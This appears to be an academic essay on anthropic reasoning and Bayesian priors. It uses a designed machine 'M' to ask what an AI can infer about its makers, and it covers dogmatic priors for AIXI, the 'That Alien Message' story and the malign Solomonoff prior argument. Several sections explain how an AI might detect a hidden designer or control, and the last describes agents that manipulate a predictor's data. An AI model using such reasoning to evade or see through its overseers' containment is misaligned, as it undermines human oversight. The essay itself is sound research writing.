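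Suppose the trap kills slowly enough that a traveller on that road has time to realise what is happening. At that moment the traveller is alive whichever road he took, so he should update in the ordinary way. His later death on one road cannot change what he should believe on the other. Otherwise the survivor's probabilities would depend on how much warning the trap would have given him. Armstrong extends the argument back through earlier generations to the origin of life. Nobody would have been alive on the branch where life failed, so he imagines a recording device there in place of an observer.

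This applies to M if the rooms are numbered from 1 to 100. On tails, every room gets a machine, and on heads, only one room, chosen at random, gets one. M knows it is in room 37. The probability that room 37 contains a running machine is 1 on tails and 1/100 on heads, so ordinary conditioning gives tails a probability of 100/101, as self-indication does. Self-sampling gives 1/2, because on tails M was equally likely to be in any of the 100 rooms.

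The neighbour could arrive at either number, depending on how she learns that machine 37 is running. If she opens door 37 on a whim and finds it running, her probability for tails should be 100/101. If the designer brings her a randomly chosen running machine and it is labelled 37, she should stay at 1/2. In *Immortal Beauty*, Jäger (2021) draws the same contrast with a lottery of 100 tickets that has either one winner or ten. If you ask about ticket 34 and it has won, you should favour ten winners. If the game master reveals a randomly chosen winner and it is number 34, you should favour neither possibility, because the probability of that was 1/100 either way.

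The disagreement is over whether M's existence is more like the opened door or the delivered machine. Armstrong's argument is persuasive when a particular thing might have failed to start and M can identify that thing. But a recording from room 37 would establish only that a machine started there. It would not show whether self-sampling is right to assume that M could have been one of the other machines.

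Armstrong also attributes many of the strange results to the prior. The hundredfold boost arose because a single coin toss determined how many machines were built. If the designer instead tosses a separate coin for each room, the expected number of machines is 50. M's existence then raises it only to 50.5, because it reveals the result of one toss and gives no information about the other 99.

### Starting more than once

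A program can also run repeatedly without remembering it. Suppose M runs once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with its memory erased between runs. This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because two wakings fit her evidence if the coin landed tails and only one does if it landed heads. Self-indication gives the same answer.

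Jäger argues that thirders must accept something odder. He changes the story in small steps, none of which seems to affect the probabilities. First the experimenters create the sleeper after the toss, so she has no earlier opinion about it. Then, on tails, they kill her and reincarnate her in a duplicate body instead of putting her back to sleep. If they bring her to life $m$ times on tails, a thirder should give heads

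$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

In the final case, God incarnates her once if the coin lands heads and infinitely many times if it lands tails. The probability of heads given by the formula goes to zero, so she should become certain of reincarnation just from noticing that she is alive.

The result is less strange for M, since people do restart programs. If tails meant a thousand runs, a machine that reasons like a thirder would be almost sure that its maker was running it repeatedly. Jäger offers two ways to understand the update. A hypothetical prior could be unsure of "I am alive now" even though no rational agent is, or rationality could require a starting bias towards many lives. These are the same two options as for self-indication with the null centre.

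The argument has a limit. If two worlds contain equally many lives, but one person lives all of them in the first world and a different person lives each of them in the second, Jäger thinks that existence favours neither world. Jäger also thinks that this case is closer to our own situation, because our theories about how many conscious bodies there are hardly depend on who occupies them. Likewise, M could not infer from its existence whether the designer had run one machine a thousand times or a thousand indistinguishable machines once each.

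### Many attempts and many universes

M might instead ask how many times its designer tried. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that a gambler who walks in, sees a double six, and concludes that the dice have been rolled many times has made a mistake. Hacking and Roger White raise the same objection to inferring many universes from the existence of life in this one.

Isaacs and colleagues disagree. One of their examples supposes either one or four universes, each with a 1/10 chance of containing an agent. The same numbers can describe a designer who makes either one attempt or four. The chance of at least one success is 0.1 with one attempt and $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34, with four. M's existence therefore multiplies the odds on four attempts by about 3.4 under self-sampling (counting only machines). Under self-indication it multiplies them by 4, the ratio of the expected numbers of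 machines.

They then prove two theorems about any rule at all that meets these conditions:

- The prior treats universes as independent draws from the same distribution, however many there are.
- Evidence is local, meaning that exact duplicates of a universe give their inhabitants the same evidence.
- The rule does not favour one world over another when their inhabited universes match in every respect relevant to evidence.
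- The agent is certain that at least one agent exists.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single universe contains any agents. By the first theorem, the odds on $n$ universes against one must rise whenever $1 < n < 1/p$. The case of two universes shows why. The probability that exactly one of them is inhabited is $2p(1-p)$, which is greater than $p$ if $p$ is below 1/2, and an extra empty universe doesn't change anyone's evidence.

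The second theorem removes the upper limit on $n$ by adding a condition: if every universe were sure to be inhabited, the agent's evidence would not favour there being only one. The odds on $n$ universes then rise by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

which approaches $1/p$ as $n$ grows. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, the odds on a vast number of attempts against one would rise almost a millionfold.

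Isaacs and colleagues present the independence condition as an idealisation, and it may describe makers less well than it describes universes. A designer who keeps trying until one machine works doesn't make a fixed number of independent attempts. If she was bound to end up with exactly one machine, M's existence is no evidence of how reliable her methods were.

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* does not dispute the theorems but defends Hacking and White by splitting up the evidence. "I exist" and "this universe exists" may each favour many universes. But if one takes this universe's existence for granted, the fact that it permits life may not favour them. In M's case, if an attempt definitely took place, the designer's other attempts did not make it more likely to succeed. Whether M should take that attempt for granted again depends on what belongs in the background. *Does the Actuality of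 Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) acknowledges that its argument likewise works only if life is part of the evidence rather than assumed from the start.

### Machines with false sensors

Self-sampling and self-indication both treat the agents' centres within a world alike. Dogramaci and colleagues call this centre indifference and worry that it leads to scepticism. Some cosmological theories predict huge numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance and have a moment of random experience. If most centres with your evidence were Boltzmann brains, then under centre indifference you could not both accept such a theory and believe you are an ordinary person.

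M could face a similar problem. Suppose that on tails only one of the hundred machines has working sensors, and the designer feeds the other 99 a recording they can't distinguish from real sensor input. If M uses self-indication and indifference, it assigns probability 99/101 to being one of the deceived machines.

The alternative is centre bias, which gives deceived centres less probability than undeceived ones in the same world. With a discount factor of 0.1, each deceived machine gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. M's probability of being deceived falls to about 0.83, and its probability for tails falls from 0.99 to 0.92. So M's trust in its sensors affects what it infers about the coin.

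Dogramaci and colleagues find that bias has awkward consequences. Suppose M's camera is off, and M knows that the wall will look red when the camera comes on. The wall is almost certainly red, but it might be white under trick lighting. If M counts as deceived only while it is looking at the trick wall, switching on the camera makes M more confident that the lighting is normal, even though M knew what it would see. It is also hard to define "deceived" without already knowing what a rational agent would believe. The paper does not choose between indifference and bias.

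Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that rationality never compels any particular assignment of purely self-locating credences, and that for practical purposes they only encode an agent's goals. If she is right, whether M's credence is 1/2 or 100/101 may matter less than what M intends to do with it, which is the starting point of anthropic decision theory.

### What M can infer about its makers

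M learns from its existence mostly how ready its makers were to build something like it. Suppose M initially thinks its designer was equally likely to be eager, and certain to build one machine, or reluctant, with a 1/4 chance of building one. M's existence then favours the eager designer by four to one under both self-indication and self-sampling. If the eager designer was instead certain to build a hundred machines, the odds are 400 to one under self-indication. Under self-sampling, they stay at four to one if M counts only machines as observers, but approach 400 to one as M counts more bystanders.

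M's existence gives it no evidence about traits that didn't affect whether machines were built, or how many. If a greedy designer and a curious one would have built the same number of machines with the same probability, M can only tell them apart by looking at what kind of machine it is. Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If she starts with every possible Welsh share of the combined population equally probable, her being born in Wales raises the probability that Wales is the larger from 1/2 to 3/4. It doesn't change her probabilities for the combined population unless her prior linked that total to the Welsh share.

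A designer who wants M to stay at 1/2 about the coin, whichever of these rules it uses, therefore has to write 1/2 in the file and also build the same number of machines on heads as on tails, all indistinguishable from the inside.

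## What continued observation does to a fixed prior

Building the same number of machines either way determines only what M believes at startup. M then keeps observing, which soon removes most ignorance in a prior.

Suppose a lamp in M's room shows red or green once an hour. M's prior strongly favours the hypothesis that the colours are random, with probability 1/2 each. The rival hypothesis is that the designer sets the lamp herself and always chooses green. The file gives the rival odds of 1 to $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. A green lamp has probability 1 under the rival and 1/2 under the random hypothesis, so each green hour doubles the rival's odds:

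$$\text{odds after } n \text{ green hours} = \frac{2^n}{2^{40}}$$

After forty green hours the odds are even. After fifty they are 1,024 to 1 in the rival's favour, and after sixty they are more than a million to 1.

Starting lower doesn't help the designer much, because the number of observations needed for M to reach even odds grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against it. To delay that point by another forty hours, she would have to square the starting odds of 1 to $2^{40}$, making them 1 to $2^{80}$. Weaker evidence takes longer. If each observation favoured M by only 1 per cent, M would need about 2,800 observations to get from 1 to $2^{40}$ to even odds.

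### What a low starting probability costs

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a general version of this result. Take a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible string of observations. A Bayesian mixture predicts with their average, weighted by the prior. Write $\mu$ for the true hypothesis, $w$ for its prior weight, and $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ observations. Then

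$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$$

because every term in the sum is zero or more, so dropping all but the true one can only make the total smaller.

The error at each step, $d_t$, is the relative entropy between the true probabilities for the next observation and the mixture's. This is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The errors therefore add up to one ratio, as *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives line by line:

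$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[d_t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the bound covers all the errors the mixture will ever make. If the designer does set the lamp, $w$ is almost exactly $2^{-40}$ and the total is at most 27.7 nats, or 40 bits. M's error is about one bit an hour for most of the first forty hours, then soon falls to almost nothing.

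Hutter derives a similar bound for decisions that don't affect what the agent observes next. Suppose M loses between 0 and 1 on each decision, and an agent that knew the truth from the start would lose $L$ in total. The square root of M's expected total loss is then at most $\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$. If the weight $w$ is $2^{-40}$ and the informed agent loses a million, M's expected loss is at most about 1,015,000.

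For the universal prior, a hypothesis with a description of $\ell$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so the total error is at most about $\ell \ln 2$. If the hypothesis fixes every observation exactly, the number of wrong guesses is also bounded. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that whenever the learner's best guess is wrong, the learner gave the true observation a probability of at most 1/2. The probability of the whole true sequence therefore at least halves with each wrong guess. It never falls below $2^{-\ell}$, so a sequence that a 1,000-bit program prints can cause at most 1,000 wrong guesses. A different universal computer changes $\ell$ by at most a constant, though the constant may be large. However, the probability of the correct next observation approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

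### When opinions merge

The mixture bound concerns the next observation. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the whole future. Let $Q$ be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations and $P$ the learner's prior over them. Suppose that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 under $Q$,

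$$\sup_{A}\, \bigl|\,P(A \mid x_{1:n}) - Q(A \mid x_{1:n})\,\bigr| \;\to\; 0$$

where $A$ ranges over all events that the full sequence settles, including "the lamp will never show red again".

A prior meets the absolute continuity condition if it has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. Two learners with such priors end up agreeing with the truth, and so with each other, however far apart they started. Leike notes that the universal prior merges in this sense with every computable distribution. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient.

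QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two agents watching the same coin. One initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the other 8/9, while the true probability is 0.65. After 600 tosses both forecasts are close to 0.65, and the distance between the agents' beliefs about the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

Neither agent has a grain of truth, though, because each spread its prior over a continuous range of biases and so gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.65. Under the true bias, the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.65, but both agents continue to give that event zero probability. Their beliefs about the whole future therefore never merge with the truth, even though their forecasts for the next toss converge on it. For continuous ranges, Hutter's total error is no longer bounded by a constant, but it grows only logarithmically with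 the number of observations.

Convergence theorems can give false comfort. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi 2009) recounts Joseph Doob's result that a learner with a suitable set of hypotheses assigns probability 1 to its own convergence on the truth. The exceptions have prior probability zero, but the true hypothesis often does too, so it may be one of them. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that even very natural priors can fail this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, Belot complains that convergence theorems require Bayesians to be arrogant, fully confident of success at things they are typically not that good at. These objections don't apply to a learner whose prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true distribution positive probability, because then merging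 has probability 1 under the true distribution itself. Such a learner can stay ignorant only if its ignorance concerns something other than its future observations, or if its own actions prevent the observations that would inform it.

### Probabilities of exactly zero

If the designer gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 0 instead of $2^{-40}$, conditioning can never raise that probability, so in Leike's terms the hypothesis is refuted from the beginning. In QuantEcon's example, an agent is certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 when it is really 0.75, so its forecast stays off by 0.45 no matter how many tosses it observes.

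A prior can also assign zero probability to a hypothesis by accident. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a learner trying to find out whether all ravens are black. If it spreads its prior evenly over every possible share of black ravens, it gives zero probability to a share of exactly 1. After seeing a thousand black ravens and no others, it expects the next one to be black with probability 1,001/1,002, but its probability that all ravens are black is still zero. So a learner can predict almost perfectly while remaining certain that the true law is false. It avoids this by giving the general law some prior probability, as the universal prior does.

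Some Bayesians want to forbid such zeros with a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Regularity. Under this rule, if an agent has a credence in a logically consistent statement, that credence should be above zero. The usual objection is that someone who spreads credence evenly over a coin's possible biases gives zero credence to "the coin is fair", which doesn't seem incoherent. Some defenders reply that the credence should be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

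The effect of a zero in M's prior depends on where the designer puts it and whether another hypothesis makes the same predictions as the excluded one. If she gives zero probability to the lamp ever showing green, the first green hour makes Bayes' rule divide by zero, and M has no posterior. If she gives zero probability to her own control of the lamp, and M's only other hypothesis is that the colours are random, M loses one bit an hour for as long as she keeps the lamp green. If M's prior also includes the possibility that the lamp is stuck, M becomes confident of a fault and predicts green as well as it would if its prior included her control.

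### When every hypothesis is false

A prior may omit the truth altogether, either because nobody thought of it or because the designer left it out deliberately. Shalizi works out what the posterior does then. For each hypothesis $\theta$, with probabilities $f_\theta$, he defines a divergence rate

$$h(\theta) = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:t})}{f_\theta(x_{1:t})}\right]$$

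which is the average error per observation from using $\theta$ in place of the truth. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence rate, and the rest lose probability exponentially fast. The conditions concern the prior and the source of the data together. Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence.

Suppose M considers only two biases for a coin, 0.3 and 0.6, and the coin is actually fair. The divergence rates are about 0.087 and 0.020. If M starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, it favours 0.6 by about 800 to 1, so it is almost certain of something false. More tosses will not remove its average error of 0.020 per toss.

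The error needn't be large. In Shalizi's example, a source emits 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. To predict it perfectly, one must know whether the current block has had an odd or an even number of 1s so far. Each hypothesis uses only a fixed number of recent symbols, so it can't determine this after a long enough run of 1s. All of the hypotheses are therefore false, but those that use more symbols approximate the source as closely as one likes. Similarly, none of the universal prior's hypotheses is exactly true of a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. Leike shows that the prior still predicts such a coin well, because it includes computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

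At the other extreme, for any learner there is a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one the learner thought less likely. The learner does no better than guessing, although someone who knew the sequence would make no mistakes. Whether such sequences matter in practice depends partly on whether the world contains something that can predict the learner. That possibility is one of the difficulties for learners that are part of the world they model.

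If a designer leaves herself out of M's hypotheses, M therefore settles on the hypothesis without her that best predicts its observations. If she never interferes, leaving her out may not make M's predictions any worse. But if she answers M's questions, M can predict her answers only as well as a hypothesis without a designer allows, and more data won't remove any error that results.

### A mind in the Game of Life

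An agent can also stay ignorant when its prior gives the truth plenty of weight. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each on or off. One fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. Suppose minds eventually evolve in a vast grid with a random starting pattern and build a learning machine. The machine tries to work out whether someone outside is running the grid on a computer or the grid is all there is.

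Both hypotheses involve the same rule and the same kind of random start, so if nobody outside ever interferes, they give the same probability to everything the machine could observe. Each observation then multiplies the odds between them by 1, and the machine ends with the odds it started with. The rules for counting observers may affect those starting odds.

Suppose one program computes the grid and prints the machine's observations, while another, 40 bits longer, computes an outer world in which somebody runs the grid, then prints the same observations. Under the universal prior, the second program starts at odds of about 1 to $2^{40}$, as did the hypothesis that the designer controls the lamp. Forty green hours brought the lamp hypothesis to even odds, but even a trillion years of data would leave the odds here unchanged, because both programs print the same observations.

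This ignorance does not make the machine's predictions worse. It matters only for decisions whose results depend on who is outside the grid. For example, if the machine considers arranging cells into a message for whoever runs it, it has to weigh the effort against its prior odds that anyone will read the message.

The equivalence has to be exact, however. If the person running the grid would have a 1 per cent chance of visibly intervening each day, then each quiet day multiplies the odds that such a person exists by 0.99. A thousand quiet days reduce the odds by a factor of more than 20,000. An intervention would raise them. The starting pattern could also raise them, because someone who didn't want to wait for evolution might translate a finished neural network into cells and place it in the grid. If a random start had only one chance in $2^{40}$ of producing that pattern, and the person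 was certain to choose it, the pattern alone would raise odds of 1 to $2^{40}$ to even.

The equivalence also limits how the makers can use the machine. It may become extremely capable inside its grid, but its observations contain nothing about the world outside. The makers can watch it and copy its ideas, but they can't ask it about a disease or a bridge in their own world without giving it evidence that they exist.

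### Predicting orbits without gravity

Hutter states that his bounds concern predicting the next observation, which doesn't require identifying the true model. The merging theorem has the same limit, because its events are sets of observation sequences and "somebody is running the grid" isn't such a set. Both results can therefore hold for a learner that is still wrong, or undecided, about what produces its data.

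Something similar happens in trained neural networks. Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could take the same step. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point. The forces it gave were inaccurate, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with each subset of the data.

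They found the same pattern with the board game Othello, where the models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the board position. Two different positions can allow the same moves, so a model that only has to predict legal moves can do so without distinguishing the positions. Models that learned more of the underlying structure did better when the researchers retrained them on new tasks that depended on it.

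*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) asks why the earlier experiment didn't produce the force law despite using as many as 20 billion tokens (the units of data a transformer reads). Its answer is that a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to generalise in one way and not another, guide which world-model it learns. In Bayesian terms, these biases act partly as a prior. The experiments used fairly small models trained for a single purpose, so they show that a model can predict accurately without learning the mechanism, but not that this usually happens.

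Ellipses and gravity lead to different predictions as soon as someone asks a new question, unlike the two hypotheses about the grid. Similarly, M might learn that the lights come on at eight and that the power fails on Sundays, and predict its room almost perfectly with no designer in its model. It would do worse at predicting what would happen in the laboratory during a fire.

### A prior that makes looking seem ruinous

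So far, M has received observations no matter what it did. If M has to act to get them, its prior can keep it from taking the necessary actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this can happen even to AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, despite its universal prior. Leike and Hutter scale the rewards so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1.

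Choose any policy that a program can compute, and call it $\pi$. It might include never opening the laboratory's log. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Now define one more environment, $\nu$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it a reward of zero at every step from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The "dogmatic prior" combines the two:

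$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which this theory permits. Because $\xi$ is still part of the mixture, every computable environment keeps a probability above zero, so the designer hasn't ruled anything out.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, its observations are equally probable under $\nu$ and $\xi$, and conditioning leaves their relative weights alone. The posterior weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Deviating is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so

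$$\text{value of deviating} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

Following $\pi$ has the same value under both. If that value is more than 0.01, the agent's only optimal action is to keep following $\pi$. The agent stops following $\pi$ only if it comes to expect almost no value from it, since it then has little to lose.

Looking at the log once would end the agent's ignorance, because a single reward above zero would refute $\nu$. But the agent avoids looking, because it assigns a 99 per cent probability to permanent ruin if it does. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, as the mixture bound would suggest, but never learns what would have followed from the actions it avoids.

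The loss of ability can be almost total. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI perform within that margin of the policy in every environment. If the policy achieves nothing useful, AIXI will achieve almost nothing useful either. They also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime, which scrambles the effects of actions so that every policy looks equally good. They consider it unnatural because it needs a universal computer whose shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime in steps.

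The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats the dogmatic prior as a notable problem for AIXI and recommends Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred would come from $\xi$, and the agent would eventually draw an environment in which opening the log looked worthwhile. Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy. But exploration can lead an agent into real traps, and the guarantee on how much reward it loses along the way assumes that it can recover from mistakes.

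A designer wouldn't need to fix M's whole policy to keep it ignorant of one thing. She could define $\nu$ so that only opening the log leads to ruin, and the same calculation would apply. As long as M and any exploration routine it ran left the log closed, the weight of $\nu$ would not change, and M could investigate everything else. M would lose only what it could have learned from the log and nowhere else. If the log contained the only wiring diagram, for example, M would leave a faulty circuit unrepaired rather than open the log.

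## How much limited data reveals about an agent's makers

A designer who keeps the log closed still has to give M some data, or M cannot learn to do anything useful. The error bounds show how much evidence M needs to overcome a low prior probability, but not how much evidence the data contains. A strong reasoner may find more evidence in a small amount of data than the designer meant to provide.

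### Three frames of a falling apple

In the short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the people of an alternative Earth have an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one every 1,005 milliseconds as seen from Earth, and always by a factor of exactly 256. Counting each brightening as 1 and each dimming as 0, people have collected 4,194,304 bits by the time the changes stop a month and a half later.

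The bits turn out to form a grid with 32 bits in each cell, and neighbouring cells resemble each other. After years of work, researchers are left with two theories, that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a world of cells like the Game of Life. To avoid theories that merely fit the data, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to discredit the leading automaton theories.

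Much later the senders try to teach the people of Earth a word for "rock". The people infer that the senders badly underestimate them and so cannot be very bright. They then work out how such creatures might have evolved, and become fairly sure that their universe is a simulation running on the senders' computer, though the senders never meant to reveal any of this.

Yudkowsky draws the moral that people use their data very inefficiently. A Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". There is a limit on what data can teach, but it is far above human performance. On average, one more bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that every surviving hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and those predicting a 1 have total probability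 $p$. A 1 then eliminates $1-p$ and a 0 eliminates $p$, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

By that standard, a photograph can easily hold the 40 bits that M needed to raise the lamp hypothesis to even odds. But bits only help if the rival hypotheses assign them different probabilities. According to the story's own commentary, a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it.

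### What the frames cannot tell apart

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) is a computational physicist's answer to the claim. The physicist grants that the first few frames teach a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, and some marks disappear round one side while others appear on the opposite side. These changes are enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that the apple's speed is changing. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. More data also need not mean more information, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on captures little more than a capped toy camera.

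Gravity is harder to infer from video. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but the pull between two apples half a metre apart is several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. No webcam could detect it, and two apples filmed falling side by side don't appear to approach each other. To measure such a pull, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

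Several other theories fit the frames just as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might naturally accelerate until something stops them, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, a reasoner must assume an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. The physicist thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, counts against this. General relativity is even harder to infer. Physicists distinguished it from Newton's theory using long records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of starlight bending round the eclipsed Sun.

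The physicist illustrates the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were generated by computer code that includes neither theory of gravity. Anyone who had deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

One commenter objects that Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same fall, so the frames support both equally, and their ranking depends on which is simpler. Einstein's field equation fits on one short line. The physicist replies that Newton's law needs fewer symbols, and that a constant downward pull needs fewer still. The commenter answers that a law can be short to state but take a lot of computation to simulate, and that only the length of the statement matters for how the world works. The universal prior is consistent with the commenter's view, because it weights programs by their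 length, regardless of running time.

Much of the dispute disappears if one separates raising a hypothesis from confirming it. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be under consideration. The physicist takes the story to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that an apple and a blade of grass would give general relativity a decent chance. The physicist's objections to that stronger claim seem right. Even Yudkowsky's claim is too modest for a learner with the universal prior, which gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame arrives.

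So M's designer can't rely on M never thinking of her. She can hope that nothing in M's data makes her existence more likely than the alternatives, but to be sure, she would have to know which details a better reasoner than herself could use. Once M has thought of the hypothesis that she exists, it can also look for the observation that would settle it.

### Structure without meaning

Some data let a reasoner recover structure but not meaning. For example, an ordinary compression program can shrink a megabyte of telemetry (the readings a machine sends to its operators) a good deal, which shows that the telemetry contains regularities. A reasoner might notice that the same four bytes in each record change slowly from one record to the next. Those bytes could be a whole number, with or without a sign and with its bytes in either order. They could also be a decimal number, or two readings from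 a pair of sensors that measure the same thing. If they are a raw temperature reading, converting it to degrees requires a table for that type of sensor, which the file does not contain.

In most pictures, neighbouring pixels are similar, so a reasoner can find an image's width by trying different widths and keeping the one that makes neighbouring pixels most alike. But a picture and its mirror image score equally well on this test. More computing power won't help the reasoner choose between them unless something else, such as writing in the picture, distinguishes left from right.

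This limits what M can learn about its surroundings from unlabelled data, but it does less to hide the designer. Fixed-length records with a slowly changing field suggest that somebody designed a format for storing measurements, and M could conclude this without knowing what the measurements are.

### A prior as evidence about its author

If M can inspect itself, its design is also data. Its programming language, the names in its code, the layout of its files and the numbers in its prior all reflect somebody's choices.

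Suppose M reads its prior and finds odds of 1 to $2^{40}$ that the designer controls the lamp, while other hypotheses of similar complexity have odds of about 1 to $2^{10}$. M thinks a designer trying to hide her control would leave such a gap with probability 1/2, and any other designer would leave one by accident with probability 1/1,000. The gap then multiplies the odds that she is hiding her control by 500. To prevent this, she would also have to lower the prior probability that the designer has something to hide, and M might notice that gap too.

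M can learn about an author from the file only if it has hypotheses that connect the two. If its prior gives zero probability to any author, M learns nothing about one even by reading the whole file. M must also be able to read the file, and a designer can prevent that more easily than she can disguise the file's contents.

It is also unclear whose uncertainty the numbers describe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask this about a mathematical model in which a designer deploys an agent while unsure of the environment and of how to write down her own preferences. Researchers commonly treat the prior in such models as the agent's initial uncertainty, but Marklund and colleagues treat it as the designer's. They argue that if the designer equips the agent with a prior, that prior is a component of the agent, and it makes little sense to judge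 the agent by one of its own components.

Under M's dogmatic prior, leaving the log closed is the best policy, but under the designer's prior it is a pointless loss. So an agent's ignorance can cause losses that we can see only by evaluating its policy under someone else's prior.

Marklund and colleagues also distinguish the designer's empirical uncertainty, which comes from lacking facts about the world, from her specification uncertainty, which comes from not yet having spent the time needed to write down something she could in principle specify. They assume that all uncertainty about her own preferences is specification uncertainty. A vague entry in M's file might therefore mean that the designer lacked facts or that she lacked time, and M would need other evidence to tell which.

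M can also learn from its surroundings. The same paper gives three reasons why the state of the world reveals what people want: they have already improved it, they keep improving it, and evolution fitted their desires to it. For instance, people need oxygen, and the Earth's air contains it, though nobody chose the amount. If M's thermometer always reads 21 degrees while it is freezing outside, M has evidence about what temperature somebody who uses the building finds comfortable, even if M's designer has removed her name from every file.

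### Simulators inside the universal prior

The universal prior's definition doesn't mention makers, but the prior may still be unsuitable for a designer who wants M to start with no opinion about them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 essay that intelligent beings inside some of the programs the prior covers would choose the data on purpose. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

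Because the universal prior ignores running time, a very short program can simulate a whole universe for billions of years. Some universes with simple laws will produce intelligent beings, who may discover that their physics is simple, realise that their behaviour therefore affects the universal prior, and search for worlds where somebody uses that prior to make an important decision. They could then make some easily specified part of their universe spell out the data the decision-maker has already seen, followed by a continuation that serves their own ends. A program that simulates their universe and prints that part matches the decision-maker's data until the decision, so conditioning cannot eliminate it before then.

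Xu estimates that such a program could plausibly take 10 to 1,000 bytes, while the data that accompany an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes of information. The rules of the Game of Life take as few as 6 bytes in a suitable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and an instruction for reading off the data another 2.

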